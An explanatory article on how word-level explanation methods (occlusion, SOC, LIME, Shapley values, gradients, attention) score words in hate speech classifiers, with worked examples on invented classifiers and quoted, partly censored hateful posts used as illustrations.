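# Explaining hate speech classifiers by their most influential words: what the explanations show and what they do not

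## What a hate speech classifier decides and what a word-level explanation claims

A hate speech classifier is a computer model that labels a piece of text, usually a social media post, as hateful or not. Platforms use classifiers to remove posts automatically or to select posts for human moderators to review. A word-level explanation of a single decision gives each word in the post a number, called its word score, for how much the word contributed to that decision. Words with high scores are called salient words, and displays usually highlight them.

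People tend to confuse several ideas when they read the highlighted words as the reasons for the decision. Distinguishing these ideas requires some knowledge of what the classifier decides and how.

### Hate speech and offensive language

Governments, platforms and researchers define hate speech differently. *Interpreting Neural Network Hate Speech Classifiers* (Cindy Wang, 2018) uses the definition from a dataset of tweets that Thomas Davidson and colleagues published in 2017. Under that definition, hate speech is language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group or is intended to demean, humiliate or insult its members. The abuse has to concern a group, so swearing at a referee is offensive language, while abuse about the referee's religion or skin colour is hate speech.

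Vocabulary alone does not determine whether a tweet is hate speech, as two examples from Cindy Wang (2018) show. In one, someone writes that being gay isn't cool and that "f\*gs dont make it to Heaven". In the other, someone jokes about "me showing up in heaven after everyone told me god hates f\*gs". Both tweets contain the slur and the word "heaven", but the person joking applies the slur to themselves to mock the people who used it against them, and nothing in that tweet expresses hatred of gay people.

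*xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions of hate speech used by the United Nations, the Council of Europe, Meta, YouTube, TikTok and several others. All of them combine hostile content with a target who has a protected characteristic, but they differ in how much weight they give to dehumanising language, calls for exclusion and incitement to violence. So "hateful" in a dataset means hateful by the rules its annotators were given, and a classifier trained on that dataset inherits both those rules and the annotators' interpretation of them.

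### From labelled posts to a probability

The labels come from people. For *HateXplain* (2021), Mathew, Saha and colleagues had three crowd workers label each of about 20,000 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab as hateful, offensive or normal, and used the majority label. They set aside 919 posts for which all three workers chose different labels. Agreement among the workers was high for the field at 0.46, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

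During training, the classifier computes a probability for each label a post could receive. The training procedure compares the result with the label the annotators chose and slightly adjusts the classifier's internal numbers so that label would get a higher probability next time. This is repeated over thousands of posts. The procedure doesn't use a definition of hate speech, so the classifier can learn any regularity in the posts that reduces the error, including one unrelated to hatred.

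The posts used to train hate speech classifiers are an unrepresentative sample. In the Davidson dataset, 5.8% of the tweets are labeled "hate", 77.4% "offensive" and 16.8% "neither", because the researchers started by searching for abusive words. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) instead drew a representative sample from a full day of Twitter and had native speakers annotate 540,000 tweets. On average across eight languages, 0.29% were hateful.

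A hate speech classifier usually outputs one or more numbers. The network in Cindy Wang's study gives three probabilities, for hate, offensive and neither, and assigns the label with the highest one. A classifier with two labels gives one probability, and someone must choose the threshold above which a post counts as hateful. Tonneau and colleagues found no threshold that worked well, because a classifier either missed much of the hate or flagged many harmless tweets. Tweets that were offensive but not hateful made up 38% of the top 0.5% by hate score. The ranking was more useful than the labels, since about half of all hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2% of scores, which is good enough to decide what moderators should look at first.

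### The kinds of classifier in use

Word-count models, the simplest kind, give each word or short phrase a weight, add up the weights for a post, and turn the sum into a probability. They need no separate explanation method, because each weight shows how much its word or phrase added. Cindy Wang (2018) mentions an early model whose strongest sign of antisemitic hate was the word "jewish" between a determiner such as "the" and a noun. The drawback is that the slur, as a single word, has the same weight in both heaven tweets.

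Convolutional and recurrent neural networks, which hate speech researchers took up around 2017, represent each word as a list of numbers and then combine the lists. A convolutional network computes features from short runs of neighbouring words. A recurrent network processes the post in order, updating a running summary at each word. Cindy Wang's classifier does both. In these networks, a word's effect depends on the words around it, so no single weight gives that effect, and word scores have to come from a separate method.

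Encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa take this further. Developers first train them to fill in missing words in a large body of ordinary text, then fine-tune them on labelled posts. The representation of each token (a word or part of a word) depends on all the other tokens in the post. Although these models are several years old, *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) describes them as dominant in hate speech detection.

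A large language model can classify hate speech from an instruction, without any labelled posts. One prompt in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) gives a definition close to Davidson's and asks for two labels, one for offensive language and one for hate speech. Its example is a tweet whose author brags about a new apartment in Columbus and calls the reader a b\*tch; the output is "offensive" and "not hate". Developers also fine-tune language models on labelled posts. *PersonaHate* (2026), for example, trains four models to answer only "yes" or "no". Such an answer makes it hard to score individual words, because it provides no number to track as the words change. Girón and colleagues obtain a number by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to "Yes" and "No", which works when the model's operator exposes those probabilities.

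Their comparison also gives an idea of how the kinds differ in quality. It uses AUC, the chance that a random hateful post gets a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. After training on a dataset called Measuring Hate Speech, BERT reached 0.869 on held-out posts from that dataset but averaged 0.742 on four others. Gemma 3 12B, a mid-sized open language model, reached 0.914 and averaged 0.896 on the same tests after the same training. With only a prompt, it reached 0.696 on Measuring Hate Speech. These models are small by the standards of late 2026, so the prompted result is weak evidence about the best ones. BERT's drop is more informative, and Girón and colleagues suspect that encoders like it owe part of their good scores to word patterns peculiar to one dataset.

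On some datasets, a model can classify most posts correctly from their individual words. In *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (2026), a word-count model got 89.7% of posts right on a dataset from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, where much of the hate is explicit. The best language model in the comparison got 93.2%.

### What the highlights look like and who wants them

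Most methods for scoring words are based on the assumption that the more important a word is to a prediction, the more the output should change when someone removes or alters it (Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2022, *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models*). If a classifier gives a post a 0.90 probability of being hateful, and 0.40 once a particular word is removed, that word scores 0.50. Scoring words by removing or masking them is called occlusion.

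Mathew and colleagues print an antisemitic post that endorses genocide, once with the words that human annotators highlighted and once for each of six classifiers with the words that the scoring method LIME picked out. LIME picked out different words for the classifiers that labeled the post correctly. Its words for BERT included several that the annotators had highlighted, but BERT still labeled the post offensive rather than hateful.

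Developers want such displays for debugging. When a classifier labels a harmless post as hateful, the highlights may show which word caused the error. The displays can also be used to check fairness. If an identity term (a word that names a social group, such as "gay" or "Muslim") has a high score in an innocuous post, the classifier may be penalising people for mentioning that group. Researchers have praised this use more often than they have tried it. Balkır and colleagues searched the literature in 2022 and found only a handful of studies that used explanations to look for bias, most of them on a few illustrative examples.

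Moderators and users want a reason for a particular decision, and in some places the law gives users a right to one. Demand for reasons is likely to grow as fewer people review posts. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Meta wants language models to handle more than 90% of review for some kinds of content by the end of the year. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports that Meta employees have complained that the systems miss nuance and take down posts they shouldn't. The company replies that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people do.

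A local explanation covers one decision, while a global explanation describes how the classifier behaves in general, for instance which words push it towards "hateful" across all posts. According to *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), users need local explanations because the decision affects them directly, global ones matter more to society at large, and developers need both. Highlights on a single post are local. Balkır and colleagues point out that somebody therefore has to decide which posts to examine, so a bias that nobody thought to look for can stay hidden.

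### Three claims in one highlighted word

Someone who sees a highlighted word may conclude that the word predicts the label in the data, that the classifier used the word, or that the word makes the post hateful. Counting how many posts with each label contain the word is enough to check the first claim. The second requires experiments on the classifier. For the third, someone has to read the post and apply a definition of hate speech.

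In the invented post "@user guess who moved in next door. Muslims. rats always find a way in, innit", "@user" stands in for a username and is harmless. It would predict the label if posts containing it were hateful more often than other posts in the training data, even if deleting it here did not change the classifier's output. "Innit" is also harmless, and it might never occur in the training data, so it could not predict the label there. Yet deleting it could halve the probability of "hateful", because the model's earlier training on ordinary text placed it close to slang that is common in the hateful posts. The insult is "rats". If that word appears in the data mainly in posts about pets and plumbing, it may not predict the label, and deleting it may barely change the output. "Rats" is hateful here only because it follows "Muslims", and a separate score for each word has trouble expressing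 that dependence.

Hate speech classifiers can rely on words and punctuation other than slurs. In one tweet that Cindy Wang (2018) examined, the prediction depended heavily on "those god damn" and not on the racial slur that the tweet also contained. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) examined tweets that a classifier trained on the Davidson data had misclassified. Apart from slurs, the most influential features included "@", "!" and "is".

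Features like these may be dataset artefacts, which predict the label because of how people collected or labelled the data, not because they make a text hateful. Researchers disagree about what the term covers. The 2021 work on "@" and "!" excludes slurs because it considers them real signs of toxicity, whereas *Competency Problems* (2021) argues that in complex language tasks any correlation between a single word and a label is spurious.

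Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the classifier used. Plausibility is how well it matches the reasons people would give or, in Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), how convincing people find it. They consider an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful possibly the worst case, because the reader trusts a wrong account of the decision. For example, a moderator who sees a slur highlighted has little reason to suspect that the classifier relied on the exclamation marks.

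An explanation can be both faithful and convincing and still accompany a bad decision. Suppose a classifier labels the heaven joke hateful because of the slur, and the explanation highlights the slur. The highlight is faithful. It also convinces a moderator who doesn't know that some gay people use the word about themselves, so the moderator removes the joke. Balkır and colleagues warn that with reclaimed slurs, the bias can look like a good justification to anyone unfamiliar with the usage.

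People who inspect the highlighted words can judge only whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful to how the classifier works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they would learn to distrust the explanations that highlight punctuation, but they would still know nothing about how the classifier works. Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful, so they prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given classifier and kind of text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls measuring this an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can change with the task and the model.

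## Scoring the words of a single post

Some methods score words by removing them and running the classifier again, while others calculate how the output would respond to tiny changes in the numbers that represent each word. Some classifiers already compute attention weights when they classify a post, so using those weights as scores requires neither step.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey these methods and conclude that all of them make assumptions about what it means for a feature to be absent, or about what to compare the input with. Two invented classifiers show why this matters for hate speech. The table gives the probability of "hateful" that each classifier assigns to the post "I hate women" and to versions with words removed. "I" is never removed, so only "hate" and "women" need scores.

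| Words the classifier receives | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "I hate" | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| "I women" | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| "I hate women" | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Both classifiers are right about the full post. A gives a high probability only when both words are present, whereas B does so whenever a post mentions women, so B would flag many harmless posts. A useful explanation of the 0.90 probability should show this difference.

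### Occlusion

Occlusion scores a word by how far the output falls without it:

score of a word = f(post) − f(post without the word)

Here f is the classifier's output, in this case the probability of "hateful". The procedure starts again from the full post for each word.

For "women", the score is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 in both classifier A and classifier B, because the subtraction doesn't use the output for "I women", the only output that differs between them. Someone who checks for bias by occluding the identity term therefore cannot tell which classifier is biased.

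The score for "hate" is 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75 in A but only 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 in B. In so short a post, the low score shows that B is responding to "women", the only word left that could keep the probability high once "hate" is removed. In a longer post, a low score for "hate" may not point to the identity term. If "hate" is removed from "I hate women, they're vermin", "vermin" can keep the probability high, and if "vermin" is removed, "hate" can do the same. Both words could therefore score close to zero even in an unbiased classifier.

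Occlusion's typical fault is that it tests each word in only one context, the rest of the post as it stands. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from film reviews. In a sentence containing "not interesting", occlusion gives "interesting" a negative score because the sentence becomes less negative without it. The score correctly describes the word's effect in this sentence, but a reader could easily conclude that the classifier treats "interesting" as a negative word in general.

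Occlusion is simple and needs only the classifier's output. A 20-word post takes 21 runs, one for the full post and one for each word.

### Sampling and occlusion

Jin and colleagues' remedy, sampling and occlusion (SOC), is to occlude the word in many contexts and average the results. A language model trained on the classifier's training texts proposes new neighbours for the word. The classifier then scores the post with those neighbours twice, once with the word in place and once with padding, a filler token, instead of it. With K sets of neighbours,

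score of a word = (1/K) × Σₖ [f(post with neighbours k) − f(the same post with the word masked)]

Jin and colleagues replaced ten neighbouring words, using 20 sets of replacements, and left the words outside that window unchanged. In a short tweet, those ten words can be nearly all the text besides the word being scored.

Suppose the language model generates "hate" as the neighbour of "women" in one of the 20 samples and neutral verbs such as "met" in the other 19, and that a neutral verb has the same effect as no verb. In classifier A, "women" adds 0.70 next to "hate" and 0.10 next to a neutral verb, so its SOC score is (0.70 + 19 × 0.10) / 20 = 0.13. In classifier B, it adds 0.70 and 0.75 respectively, so its score is (0.70 + 19 × 0.75) / 20, or about 0.75, and SOC clearly separates the two classifiers.

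But the result depends on the language model. If its training texts came from a forum where half the sentences about women were hateful, ten of the 20 neighbours might be "hate", and the score in A would rise to 0.40 without any change to the classifier. An SOC score is also less specific to the post than an occlusion score. It measures how the classifier treats the word in text that the language model is likely to produce, which Jin and colleagues call a global explanation problem.

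They tested SOC on a BERT classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. For whole phrases, the scores' correlation with people's ratings was 0.66 with SOC and 0.41 with plain occlusion. For single words, the scores' correlation with the weights in a word-count model was 0.63 with SOC and 0.22 with plain occlusion. This second comparison is designed in a way that favours SOC, because a word-count model also gives a word the same weight in every context. More samples improved the results, and so did a wider window, up to a point. Filling the context with padding instead of sampled words gave much worse results.

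In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) applied SOC to BERT hate speech classifiers trained on posts from Gab and Stormfront. They chose it because some words are offensive only in combination with particular groups, and because SOC can score phrases as well as words and arrange them in a hierarchy. The method requires many runs of the classifier. With 20 samples, each word needs 40 runs, so a 20-word post needs 800, in addition to the sampling of neighbouring words.

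### LIME

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it as a way to explain any classifier by fitting a much simpler model to its behaviour around one input. For a post, it works like this:

1. Make many copies of the post, each with some words removed at random.
2. Run the classifier on every copy.
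3. Give each copy a weight, higher the more closely it resembles the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's outputs from which words are present.
5. Use the coefficients of that model as the word scores.

The linear model has the form g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ, where zᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is missing. LIME picks the coefficients φ that minimise

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

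where the sum runs over the copies, π(z) is the weight of a copy, and Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps the number of words in the explanation small.

A two-word post has only four possible copies, so the fit is easy to check. In this example, the full post has a weight of 1, a copy missing one word has 0.5, and a copy missing both has 0.1, with no penalty. "Women" then scores 0.58 in A and 0.71 in B, and "hate" scores 0.63 in A and 0.11 in B. If all four copies had counted equally, "women" would have scored 0.40 in A. The weighting rule, which users of a LIME display rarely see, therefore raises that score by almost half.

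The weighted fit for classifier A also shows how rough the linear model can be. It predicts 0.86 for the full post, close to the classifier's 0.90, but an impossible −0.35 for "I" alone. A linear model cannot reproduce a classifier that reacts mainly to a combination of words, and LIME's weighting allows larger errors on the copies with low weights.

LIME's other weakness is its randomness. Longer posts have too many possible copies to try them all, so two runs on the same post can sample different copies and rank the words differently. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against overlooking the uncertainty in how LIME produces an explanation. The user sets the number of copies, which affects how much computation LIME needs. Rerunning LIME with several random seeds is an easy way to check whether the top words are stable.

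The scores also depend on how the text was prepared. Nandini and Schmid (2023), in *Explaining Hate Speech Classification with Model-Agnostic Methods*, ran LIME on a BERT classifier trained on a balanced sample of the Davidson tweets. Before training, they removed emojis, common function words and pronouns, and reduced the remaining words to their stems. Removed words cannot receive a score, so no explanation of this classifier could show whether "they" or "you" mattered, although pronouns often determine whom an insult is aimed at.

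### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. When the rule is applied to a post, the words are the participants and the classifier's output is the proceeds. If the words are added one at a time, each is credited with the change in output that results from adding it. A word's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

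To build "I hate women" from "I", the words "hate" and "women" can be added in two orders. Adding "women" first changes the classifier's output from its score for "I" to its score for "I women", while adding it second changes the output from the score for "I hate" to the score for "I hate women".

| | Credit if first | Credit if second | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "women" in A | 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10 | 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 | 0.40 |
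| "hate" in A | 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15 | 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75 | 0.45 |
| "women" in B | 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75 | 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 | 0.725 |
| "hate" in B | 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15 | 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 | 0.125 |

B's output depends overwhelmingly on the identity term, while A's depends about equally on the two words. The Shapley values show this difference, but the occlusion score for "women" did not. The occlusion scores are the "credit if second" column, so occlusion considers only the orders in which the word comes last.

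The two methods also treat combinations of words differently. In A, "hate" adds 0.15 by itself and "women" adds 0.10, but together they add 0.85, so 0.60 comes from the combination. Occlusion counts the full 0.60 toward each word, so the scores in A add up to 1.45, more than the output could ever rise. Shapley values split it evenly, 0.30 each, and add up to exactly 0.85, the difference between the full post and "I" alone. But the separate word scores don't show that 0.60 of the 0.85 came from putting the two words together, which is often the main thing to know about hate speech. Some extensions of Shapley values therefore report separate scores for pairs of words.

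For a post with n words the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with word i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other words, |S| is the number of words in the set, and v(S) is the classifier's output when only those words are present. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gives the main argument for using Shapley values. It proves that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of word scores, including LIME, only Shapley values meet three requirements: the scores add up to the output, a missing word scores zero, and a word's score does not fall if the classifier changes so that the word contributes more in every context. The proof takes v(S) as given, however, so someone still has to decide what counts as the classifier's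 output "without" a word.

Cost is the obvious obstacle. Twenty words can be present or missing in 1,048,576 combinations, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates the values from a sample of combinations. It fits the same kind of linear model as LIME, without the penalty and with different weights:

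π(z) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

where k is the number of words present and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of n. In a 20-word post, a combination with one word present or one word missing has a weight of 0.05, while a combination of ten words has a weight of about 0.000001. The weight is infinite for the full post and the empty one, which in practice means that the linear model has to match the classifier exactly at both.

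This gives the right answer for classifier A. Matching the two ends requires φ₀ = 0.05 and scores for "hate" and "women" that add up to 0.85. The remaining two combinations have equal weights, so the fit minimises (0.15 − φ for "hate")² + (0.10 − φ for "women")². The solution is 0.45 for "hate" and 0.40 for "women", the same as before. LIME's weights come from a rule of thumb. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that replacing them with the Shapley weights considerably changes how credit for non-additive effects is divided among the words.

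Scores computed from a sample of word combinations are estimates. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert, 2020) compared the original method with a new, unbiased version and found that the original has negligible bias and much less random variation. It also provides ways to calculate how uncertain the scores are and to detect when more sampling would no longer change them. Anyone who reports that one word outranks another by a small margin ought to check both first.

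KernelSHAP's typical fault is that it runs the classifier on many texts unlike anything in the classifier's training data. Most combinations of ten words out of 20 are not sentences anyone would write, but the classifier's outputs on them still count towards the scores.

### Gradients

The methods so far use only the classifier's inputs and outputs, while gradient methods also use its internal calculations. A neural classifier turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and everything after that is arithmetic. We can therefore calculate how steeply the output would rise or fall if one of those numbers changed very slightly. This slope is the gradient. A single backward pass through the network, the same calculation developers use in training, gives the slopes for all the tokens at once.

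Input times gradient multiplies each number in the embedding by its slope. This estimates how much the number contributes by assuming that the slope would stay the same down to zero, which it usually doesn't. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 0.993 at x = 1, but by then the curve has flattened and its slope is only 0.034. Both the gradient and input times gradient would make the feature look almost irrelevant. Similarly, when a classifier gives a post a probability of hate near 1, the slopes can be tiny for the very words that raised the probability.

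Integrated Gradients avoids the problem by adding up slopes along a whole path. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information, and move in a straight line to the real input. For text they suggest a baseline of embeddings made up of zeros. The score of each number in the embedding is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

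where x is the real input, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice a computer replaces the integral with an average over a number of steps, typically 20 to 300 according to Sarpong and Commey. The scores add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline. In the example above, Integrated Gradients gives 0.993, the full rise.

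The two invented classifiers can be treated in the same way if one imagines a dial for each word, h for "hate" and w for "women", that turns smoothly from 0 (missing) to 1 (present). The simplest formulas that pass through the four outputs are

A: f = 0.05 + 0.15h + 0.10w + 0.60hw

B: f = 0.05 + 0.15h + 0.75w − 0.05hw

At the full post, with both dials at 1, the slope for w is 0.10 + 0.60 = 0.70 in A and 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.70 in B, so the plain gradient, like occlusion, cannot distinguish A from B. Integrated Gradients turns both dials up together from zero and averages the slope along the way. The slope for w grows from 0.10 to 0.70 in A, averaging 0.40, and shrinks from 0.75 to 0.70 in B, averaging 0.725. These averages equal the Shapley values, but only because the formulas are so simple. A real network can behave strangely between the baseline and the input, where the embeddings correspond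 to no word, and the scores then partly reflect its behavior on inputs that could never occur.

DeepLIFT is related to Integrated Gradients but needs less computation. It compares the activity of every unit in the network with its activity on a reference input, and passes the differences back from the output to the words in one pass. As with Integrated Gradients, the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the post and the reference. For simple networks the two methods give similar scores, but Sarpong and Commey note that the equivalence does not hold in networks with attention, such as BERT.

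### Attention weights

In BERT and similar networks, each token's representation in one layer is a mix of the representations in the layer before, combined using attention weights. For each token, these weights are positive and add up to 1. A BERT classifier places a special token in front of the post and bases its decision on that token's final representation. Attention-based explanations therefore usually score a word by the special token's attention weight for that word.

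The standard version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 attention mechanisms each, and every mechanism has its own set of weights, so the user has to select or average them. Attention rollout averages each layer's table of weights with a table in which every token attends only to itself, then multiplies the resulting tables together. This traces how information from each word could reach the top of the network.

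Attention weights take almost no extra computation to obtain, because the classifier already produces them when it makes a prediction. But they have no sign and do not refer to a class, so a high weight on "women" does not show whether the word pushes the output towards "hateful", away from it, or in neither direction. Researchers also dispute whether attention explains a prediction at all.

### Choices that change the scores

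Two people can apply the same method to the same post and classifier and get different scores. Scores from different methods differ even more. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey argue that we can learn about the classifier from such a disagreement only if the methods share the same assumptions about absence and comparison.

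The largest of these assumptions is about what replaces a removed word. Deleting the word shortens the post and may leave broken grammar. BERT's mask token keeps the position open, but the token is common only in BERT's first round of training and normally absent when BERT is trained to detect hate speech. Kennedy and colleagues use padding tokens. Substituting a real word keeps the sentence natural, but the score then depends on which word is chosen. Suppose classifier A gives "I hate women" 0.90, "I hate Mondays" 0.04 and "I hate immigrants" 0.91. "Women" then scores 0.86 against "Mondays" and −0.01 against "immigrants". The second score means that A treats hatred of the two groups alike, not that the word "women" is irrelevant.

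Averaging over many replacements reduces the influence of any one of them, but someone has to choose which words to draw from. One option is to draw words regardless of context, which produces odd sentences. The other is to draw words that fit the context, but after "I hate" in a hateful forum, these could mostly be names of other groups. This choice is a version of a wider disagreement about Shapley values, which Sarpong and Commey describe. Janzing and colleagues recommend ignoring the context for almost all uses, because otherwise a feature can get credit merely for being correlated with another. Aas and colleagues object that this tests the model on inputs that never occur. Ignoring the context seems better for finding out what a classifier reacts to, provided the odd sentences don't produce erratic outputs.

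For Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, the same decision takes the form of a baseline. If the baseline for classifier A is changed from "I" to "I hate", then "hate" scores zero because it is the same in the baseline and the post, and "women" receives the entire difference of 0.70. Neither result is wrong, because the first explains why the post scores higher than an almost empty one, and the second explains why it scores higher than "I hate". Sarpong and Commey also report a finding by Sturmfels and colleagues that a zero baseline and an average baseline can disagree about the sign of most scores. Running the classifier on the baseline itself is useful, because if a string of zeros already gets a 0.40 probability of being hateful, the scores account only for the difference between 0.40 and the post's probability.

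A word's score depends on whether the method explains a probability or a logit, the raw number that a network computes before converting it to a probability. With two classes, the difference between their logits equals the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is what Kennedy and colleagues explain. When a probability is close to 0 or 1, even a large change in log-odds barely changes it. A word that raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.91 scores 0.41 in probability and 2.3 in log-odds. A word that raises it from 0.99 to 0.999 also scores 2.3 in log-odds, but only 0.009 in probability. In classifier B, "women" has a Shapley value of 0.725 out of 0.85 in probability, or 85% of the total. In log-odds it has 3.96 out of 5.14, or 77%. Probabilities are easier to explain to a moderator, but log-odds keep the scores from becoming tiny when the classifier is nearly certain.

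Each score also applies to a particular class. For a classifier with the labels "hate", "offensive" and "neither", removing a slur might lower the probability of "hate" by 0.45 and raise that of "offensive" by the same amount. The slur then scores 0.45 in an explanation of "hate" and −0.45 in an explanation of "offensive". Some displays explain whichever label the classifier chose, so the meaning of a positive score can change from one post to the next. Others explain the correct label. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) lists words with negative scores in film reviews, such as "effective" at −0.93 in "effective but too-tepid biopic". People had rated that review neutral, and the network came closer to their rating without the word, so the score doesn't mean that "effective" is a negative word.

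Encoders split rare words, including the misspelt slurs that people use to evade filters, into several tokens, each with its own score. These scores must be combined to score the word. If the two halves of a word score 0.30 and −0.10, the word scores 0.20 by addition, 0.10 by averaging and 0.30 by taking the larger. Addition is the natural choice for methods whose scores are meant to add up to the output. With occlusion, it is better to remove all the pieces together, because the classifier may recognise a slur from half of it. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Yifan Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) made a similar choice for posts with several identity tokens. They used the score with the largest absolute value and found that sums and averages gave similar results.

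Gradient methods require one more decision, which is how to combine the scores they give to every number in a token's embedding. The standard version of BERT has 768 of these numbers per token. Taking the mean of the scores keeps the sign, while the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squares, keeps only the size. Suppose an embedding has just three numbers, with scores of 0.4, −0.3 and −0.1. Their mean is 0 and their L2 norm is 0.51, so the word seems to matter only if we use the norm. But scores of −0.4, −0.3 and −0.1, which all count against "hateful", have the same norm. A display based on the norm would highlight a word that made the post look harmless as brightly as an insult. Whether losing the sign matters depends on the use, and for detecting biased predictions the norm did better than the mean.

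Finally, someone decides which parts of the input can receive a score. In the worked example, "I" got none because it stayed fixed. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) says that a set of scores must specify the output, the kind of number it explains, and what is held fixed. This matters more for models that generate text, because their inputs also include the instructions and the model's own earlier words.

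### Comparing the methods

The choice of method depends first on access to the classifier. Occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP work with any classifier that returns a probability, including one that a company offers only as an online service. SOC also needs a suitable language model. Gradients and attention weights require access to the network's internals, so in practice they are available only to developers and to researchers with open models.

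Running times depend heavily on the size of the classifier. Yifan Wang et al. (2025) measured them on 200 online comments with BERT and with Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters. On BERT, every method took a third of a second or less per comment. On Qwen3-4B, occlusion took 4.2 seconds and computing a gradient took 0.24. Integrated Gradients took 1.8 seconds but needed 102 gigabytes of memory, spread over two processors, while occlusion needed 16.

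KernelSHAP was faster than occlusion on both models, even though it approximates a calculation with millions of combinations. Its speed depends on how many combinations the user samples. If each model run took about as long as it did in occlusion, KernelSHAP sampled fewer than half as many combinations as there were tokens in a comment. That is very little data for fitting one score per token, so the timings don't show how long it takes to compute accurate Shapley values.

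Occlusion is a reasonable first check on an identity term, but it isn't enough on its own. In the worked example, one more run, on "I women", would have revealed the problem with classifier B. Shapley values and SOC build this kind of test into the score by including contexts without the hostile words.

The table gives the number of runs for a post of 20 words, each a single token. The times are in seconds per comment and come from Yifan Wang et al.

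| Method | Access needed | Runs of the classifier | Time on BERT / Qwen3-4B | What the score means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Output | 21 | 0.33 / 4.20 | Fall in the output when the word disappears from this post |
| SOC | Output, plus a language model | 800 with 20 samples | not measured | Average fall when the word disappears, over likely neighbouring words |
| LIME | Output | One per altered copy | not measured | Weight of the word in a linear imitation of the classifier near this post |
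| Exact Shapley values | Output | 1,048,576 | not measured | Average change when the word arrives, over all orders of arrival |
| KernelSHAP | Output | One per sampled combination | 0.14 / 1.37 | Estimate of the Shapley value |
| Gradient | Internal numbers | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0.03 / 0.24 | Sensitivity of the output to a tiny change in the word's embedding |
| Input times gradient | Internal numbers | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0.03 / 0.24 | Estimated contribution if that sensitivity were constant |
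| Integrated Gradients | Internal numbers | 20 to 300 forward and backward | 0.06 / 1.78 | The word's share of the difference between the post and a baseline |
| Attention weights | Attention weights | 1 forward | 0.03 / 0.11 | Weight of the word in the network's internal mixing, without sign or class |

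## Reading the score of one word

A high score for "women" in "I hate women" can mean that the classifier would have given a different label without the word, or that it would give the same label to almost any post containing the word. Most scoring methods blend these two meanings. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) measures them separately, as word necessity and word sufficiency. In a good classifier, "women" should be fairly necessary here, because hate speech needs a target group and "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. But it should hardly be sufficient, because mentioning women is not in itself hateful.

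### Two scores for each word

Word necessity is the probability that the prediction flips when something else takes the word's place. Word sufficiency is the probability that the prediction holds when the word stays and other text takes the place of the rest. The formal definitions refer to a text c that is similar to the post. Let y be the label that the classifier f gives the post, y′ the other label, a the word, and a′ anything else in the same position. Then

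necessity = P( f(c with a changed to a′) = y′, given that c contains a and f(c) = y )

sufficiency = P( f(c with a′ changed to a) = y, given that c contains a′ and f(c) = y′ )

For a hateful post, the formal version of sufficiency therefore starts from harmless texts without the word and measures how many become hateful when the word is added. To save computation, Balkır and colleagues drop the conditions on f(c) when they estimate the scores. Word sufficiency differs from the "sufficiency" metric that researchers use to grade a whole set of highlighted words.

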